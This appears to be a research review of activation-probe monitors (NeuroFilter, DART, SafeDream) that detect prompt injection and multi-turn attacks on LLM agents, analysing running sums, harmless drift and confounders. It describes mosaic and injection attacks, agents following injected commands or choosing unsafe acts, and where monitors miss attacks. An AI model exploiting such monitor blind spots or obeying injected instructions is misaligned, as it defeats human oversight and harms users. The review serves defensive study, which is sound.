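Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools over many steps to carry out a task. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, give the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, summarizes it, and emails the summary to someone outside the company. Each step can look safe on its own, but together they leak data, so a monitor that scores each step separately could miss the leak.

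Two monitors from 2026, NeuroFilter and DART, measure how far each new message or tool result moves the model's activations in a harmful direction, and add up these movements. For one kind of attack, DART's total worked well only after the researchers removed the drift that harmless activity causes.

### Activation velocity

Before either monitor, *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) scored a change in activations to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document so that a model reading it follows them instead of the user's. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token before and after the model read the document, and trained a linear probe on the difference. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on all six models tested, but the method measured the change over only one step.

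Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, extended it to whole conversations. If *a*ₜ is the activation after the user's message at turn *t*, the activation velocity is

*v*ₜ = *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁.

A linear probe with weights *w*, trained on these velocities, gives each turn the score *v*ₜ·*w*. NeuroFilter adds up the scores so far and flags the conversation when the total passes a threshold.

The main test concerns privacy. An agent with access to a patient's records talks to an insurance agent, who may ask about the policy and the latest hospital visit but not about the rest of the medical history. In the attacks, GPT-4o mini plays the insurance agent and works towards the forbidden information over 20 turns. The test used 80 conversations, half for training and half for testing. In three models, NeuroFilter detected every test attack within three turns. It raised few false alarms, although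 in one model it flagged 10% of the harmless conversations at the second turn.

Das and Fioretto also tested mosaic attacks, which split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions whose answers can be combined. Accuracy was above 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% in six models. The attacks' goals ranged from hate speech to unlicensed legal advice, which makes them harder to capture with one direction.

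### What the running sum measures

DART comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. It divides an agent's run into segments. Each segment contains one new piece of context, such as a user message or a tool result, together with whatever the agent wrote just before it. Let *h*₀ be the activation after the system prompt alone, and *h*ᵢ₊₁ the activation at the last token of segment *i*, counting from 0. The transition caused by segment *i* is

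δᵢ = *h*ᵢ₊₁ − *h*ᵢ,

and its score is *r*ᵢ = δᵢ·*u*, where *u* is a direction that separates harmful transitions from harmless ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the running sum *A*ₜ = *r*₀ + … + *r*ₜ exceeds a threshold.

Written out for three segments, the sum is

*A*₂ = (*h*₁ − *h*₀)·*u* + (*h*₂ − *h*₁)·*u* + (*h*₃ − *h*₂)·*u* = (*h*₃ − *h*₀)·*u*.

The running sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate activations cancel and it depends only on the current activation and the starting one. If every run has the same system prompt, *h*₀·*u* is constant, so ranking runs by the sum at any given step gives the same order as ranking them by an ordinary probe on the current activation.

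Adding up the transitions therefore contributes no information by itself. Any advantage must come from the reference point, the direction, or the division into segments. Subtracting *h*₀ helps if agents have different system prompts, because it removes whatever the prompt adds to the score. Training on transitions can also give a better direction than training on whole activations, because subtracting one activation from another cancels much of what they share. Dividing the total into segment scores shows how much each segment contributed.

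On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests in four simulated workplaces, Wang and colleagues trained directions on three workplaces and tested them on the fourth. Scoring single transitions gave an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.884 for scoring whole activations. Das and Fioretto found little difference between a probe trained on velocities and one trained on the total displacement since the start. The velocity probe raised one false alarm, and the displacement probe missed two attacks of a kind absent from its training data.

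A telescoping sum of changes equals the current score minus the starting score, so it can't build up weak evidence in the way one might expect. If four messages in a row each leave the activation 1 unit above its starting score, the running sum is 1 after every message, because the score doesn't change after the first. The sum grows only if each message pushes the activation further.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a sum that does build up. Their monitor turns the activation at each turn into a risk score Λₜ, subtracts the average score κ of harmless conversations, and never lets the total fall below zero:

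*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

If each of the four messages scores 1 above the baseline, *G* rises from 1 to 4. With a threshold of 3, this monitor would catch the attack, while the telescoping sum would miss it. On the main benchmark, removing this part of SafeDream raised its false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, but also raised the share of attacks detected from 88.7% to 93.8%. The sum may therefore have acted partly like a stricter threshold.

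*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate observer model to estimate the risk at each point of a run. DART needs no second model, and even an implementation that reprocessed the whole context at each step took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds.

### How harmless drift hides an attack

A direction that separates harmful transitions from harmless ones doesn't have to give harmless ones a score of zero. Suppose each harmless step scores 0.1 on average, and a harmful instruction adds a single jump of 2. The jump is 20 times the size of an ordinary step, so a monitor looking at individual steps would easily find it. The sums are much less clear:

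| Run | Running sum at the end | Sum without the drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 harmless steps | 4 | 0 |
| 10 steps, including the harmful jump | 3 | 2 |

The harmless run scores higher than the attack because it is longer. A threshold above 4 would avoid the false alarm but miss the attack. If the attacked run continued, its sum would pass 4 only at step 21, and half of that total would come from ordinary drift. Drift causes an offset shift that grows with every step, so no fixed threshold can correct for it.

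In real runs the drift can also be negative, which hides attacks in another way. With a drift of −0.1 per step, a jump of 2 at step 30 raises the sum only from about −3 to −1, so the highest value in the run is still the −0.1 at the first step. A monitor that compares runs by their highest value would then be comparing values from the start of each run, before any attack.

Wang and colleagues observed this on ASEval, a benchmark in which harmful instructions appear partway through otherwise harmless tool use. In a diagnostic run with two Qwen3 models, the sum peaked on the opening segment in all 40 harmful runs, although the first injected instruction arrived at turn 3.75 on average. The AUROC for whole runs was 0.41 in one model and 0.48 in the other, but the same directions ranked individual segments fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.79. The directions did detect the harm, but the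 way the scores were combined obscured it, much as averaging over tokens did in Google DeepMind's first misuse probes.

### Removing the drift

DART starts with the difference of means *w* between harmful and harmless transitions. It then removes the part of *w* that lies along the average harmless transition:

*u* = *w* − (*w·m*)*m*,

where *m* is the average harmless transition scaled to length 1. In a two-coordinate example, let the average harmless transition be (1, 0), the harmful jump (0, 2), and *w* = (0.1, 1). Harmless steps then score 0.1 and the jump scores 2, as before. The correction changes the direction to (0, 1), so harmless steps score 0 on average and the jump still scores 2.

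This removes the average drift but not the variation around it. If harmless steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum over 16 steps has a standard deviation of 2, which is as large as the harmful jump. The researchers therefore also remove the directions along which harmless transitions vary most, which they find by principal component analysis. The results for Qwen3-8B on ASEval show that both corrections are necessary:

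| Removed from the direction | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.712 | 33% | 0% |
| Average harmless transition | 0.750 | 45% | 20% |
| Average and one component | 0.912 | 72% | 0% |
| Average and 15 components | 0.958 | 78% | 0% |

The developer makes the whole correction when fitting the direction, so it adds no computation while the agent is running. Scores for single segments are about as informative with the correction (AUROC 0.685) as without it (0.697), so the gain comes from removing what accumulates in the sum rather than from detecting harm better in each segment.

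Wang and colleagues then checked what the removed directions represent in two models. The average harmless transition mostly reflects position in the run, which explains 57% of the variation along it in Qwen3-8B and 65% in Qwen3-32B. The largest components separate tool results from user messages, and some of the smaller ones distinguish one tool from another. Segment length explains at most 21% of the variation along any component they examined.

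These properties are unrelated to harm, but they all change as an agent works. If a probe's reading depends even slightly on them, it will drift during an ordinary session while the model's representation of harm stays the same.

### Results on two kinds of attack

The researchers tested DART on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. ASEval runs had 6.7 segments on average, of which 1.8 contained an injected instruction. In the other benchmark, MT-AgentRisk from *Unsafer in Many Turns*, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look permissible, so every turn contributes to the attack. These are the results before and after the removal of harmless drift, with a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless runs:

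| Model | ASEval: AUROC | ASEval: attacks caught | MT-AgentRisk: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.712 → 0.958 | 33% → 78% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 → 0.897 | 25% → 75% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.603 → 0.979 | 7% → 75% | 15% → 5% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.710 → 0.943 | 40% → 60% | 28% → 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.573 → 0.946 | 12% → 85% | 35% → 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.651 → 0.942 | 10% → 78% | 30% → 17% |

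The improvement on ASEval is large in every model, with AUROCs rising from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98 and catch rates from 7–40% to 60–85%. After the correction, none of the 40 harmless ASEval runs raised an alarm. At the intended false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance of this would be about 1.5%, so the threshold was probably stricter than planned. A looser one might have caught more attacks.

In 13% to 16% of the flagged runs, the sum crossed the threshold before the first injected instruction arrived, so the catch rates include some alarms that the injection could not have caused. It's unclear why these early alarms occurred, given that the harmless runs raised none.

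On MT-AgentRisk, the monitor caught every attack in all six models, even without the correction, and the AUROC was at least 0.99. The correction reduced false alarms in four of the models, which brought the average false alarm rate across all six to 12%.

These nearly perfect results are weaker evidence for accumulation than they appear. The attacks averaged only 3.2 turns, and in many of them the alarm came on the first turn, when there was nothing to accumulate. The opening request must often have already differed from a harmless one, perhaps in how the model represents its purpose, or perhaps only in subject and wording. Wang and colleagues don't compare DART with a classifier that sees only the text, which is the comparison that raised doubts about probes for user attributes.

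ASEval is more informative about drift, because the attack makes up only about a quarter of each run. But it doesn't show small harmful steps adding up either, since an injected instruction can cause a single large jump. Neither benchmark contains a long attack made entirely of small steps, which is the case that motivates the method.

### Finding the segment and acting on it

When the sum crosses the threshold, DART attributes the attack to the segment with the highest score so far. On ASEval, that segment was an injected one 78% to 83% of the time in five of the six models, whereas a random choice would pick an injected segment 22% to 30% of the time. MT-AgentRisk has no single correct answer, because every turn is part of the attack.

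The score measures a segment's effect given everything before it. If an earlier message sets up a harmful plan and a later file, harmless on its own, supplies the last missing detail, the score could attribute the harm to the file. Each segment also includes the agent's preceding output, so the score can't separate the effect of a tool result from that of the agent's decision to request it.

DART then adds a reminder to the context. It quotes the blamed segment, warns the agent that the conversation is heading towards an unsafe outcome, and tells it not to carry out that step or the wider task. The average effects were:

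| Benchmark | Attack success without DART | Attack success with DART | Harmless runs without a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-AgentRisk | 84% | 25% | 93% → 85% |
| ASEval | 97% | 52% | 97% → 97% |

ToolShield, an existing defence that gives the agent fixed safety advice about each tool, reduced attack success on MT-AgentRisk only to 55%. An attack counts as successful here if the agent's final response isn't a refusal, even if the agent tried to help but did no damage. The last column also counts every response that isn't a refusal, whether or not the agent completed the task.

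DART's reminder often fails to stop attacks that DART has flagged. On MT-AgentRisk, DART flagged every attack, but Qwen3-32B still went ahead in 53% of runs despite the reminder. On ASEval, DART caught about 75% of attacks on average, but attack success fell by only 45 percentage points. If the missed attacks succeeded as often as before, the reminder worked in roughly three out of five flagged runs.

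On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, the reminder raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, although with only 15 runs. The researchers attribute this to a small model treating the quoted instruction as a new command and following it. Replacing the suspected tool result with a note that the system had withheld it kept attack success at 9% or below in every model tested, but usually left more of the user's tasks unfinished.

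Wang and colleagues also tried steering Qwen3-14B away from the harmful direction. At the best layer and strength, the agent avoided the injected action and continued with the user's task in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for the reminder. Only strong steering in the middle layers had this effect. Steering did almost nothing in late layers, even though the direction separated attacks from clean text most widely there. As in Jayabahu's game, the activations that are easiest to read aren't necessarily the ones that control the answer.

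### Harm or just a new instruction

For prompt injection, DART's direction seems to detect instructions more than harm. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B tool results containing either a harmful command or a harmless one in the same wording. The monitor flagged 100% of the harmful commands and 98% of the harmless ones. It never flagged long harmless text without a command, so it wasn't responding to length.

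Harmful commands scored higher than harmless ones, and the activations contained enough information to tell them apart. But at the threshold in use, the presence of any command was enough to trigger the monitor. The presence of a command is a confounder in the training data, because only the attacked runs contain injected commands.

It may be acceptable for a monitor to flag harmless instructions as well as harmful ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a model should never follow instructions in a document it was only supposed to read, even if they are harmless, and a monitor for that rule should flag both kinds. However, it would probably also flag an agent whose user had asked it to follow the installation steps on a web page.

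The same confounder could explain why DART is worse at detecting an agent's own misconduct. In Agent-SafetyBench, the agent chooses the unsafe act itself, without any injected command. A direction refitted on that benchmark reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.71 in the more capable models, and a more complex classifier did no better. The researchers conclude that an external command changes the activations a lot, while an agent's bad decision produces activations much like those of an ordinary decision.

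DART can also miss harm because it takes only one activation, at the end of each segment. It might miss a harmful instruction followed by a page of ordinary text, much as Doda's last-token probes missed harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. In *TrajGuard* (2026), activations during jailbreaks often looked harmless at the end of the prompt and moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its reply. DART includes the agent's output only when the next segment arrives, which may be after the agent has acted.

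### Whether a fixed direction keeps its meaning

The running sum is a frozen probe's score relative to a reference point, so it can stay near zero despite large transitions if a long session changes the direction along which the model represents harm. Removing drift doesn't fix this, because it only corrects the scores of harmless activity.

The directions seem to be specific to their setting. Das and Fioretto found that the privacy direction for the insurance conversations was almost perpendicular to the one for a scheduling assistant at every layer of the same model. A general harmfulness probe never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts. When Wang and colleagues applied DART to two-step injection attacks, the AUROC was 1.00 in four models but 0.14 in Qwen3-14B, so in that model the attacks mostly scored lower than harmless runs. The test used only ten runs of each kind, but an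 AUROC that far below 0.5 is unlikely to be chance.

DART therefore needs a separate direction for each model, fitted to the agent's own tools and tasks. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted the direction on 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs and tested it on another 40 of each. With so few test runs, a catch rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Before deploying DART, a developer would also need labelled attacks from the setting where it will be used.

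The runs were also short, with only three to seven segments, whereas coding agents can work for hundreds of turns. The change in activations may not be steady either. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports a gradual movement away from refusal over a conversation, with sudden shifts when the context assigns the model a role. None of these studies refitted a direction late in a long session to check whether it still matched the original.

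The correction for drift also covers only the harmless variation in the fitting data. A new tool, or a conversation that draws the model away from its assistant persona, could add a kind of drift that the correction doesn't remove. A developer can look for this without attack examples by checking whether the average score of harmless transitions is still close to zero. But that check isn't sufficient, because in Llama-3.1-8B the uncorrected direction had an average harmless score of only −0.72 on ASEval, yet the sum still peaked on the opening segment in 60% of the harmful runs.
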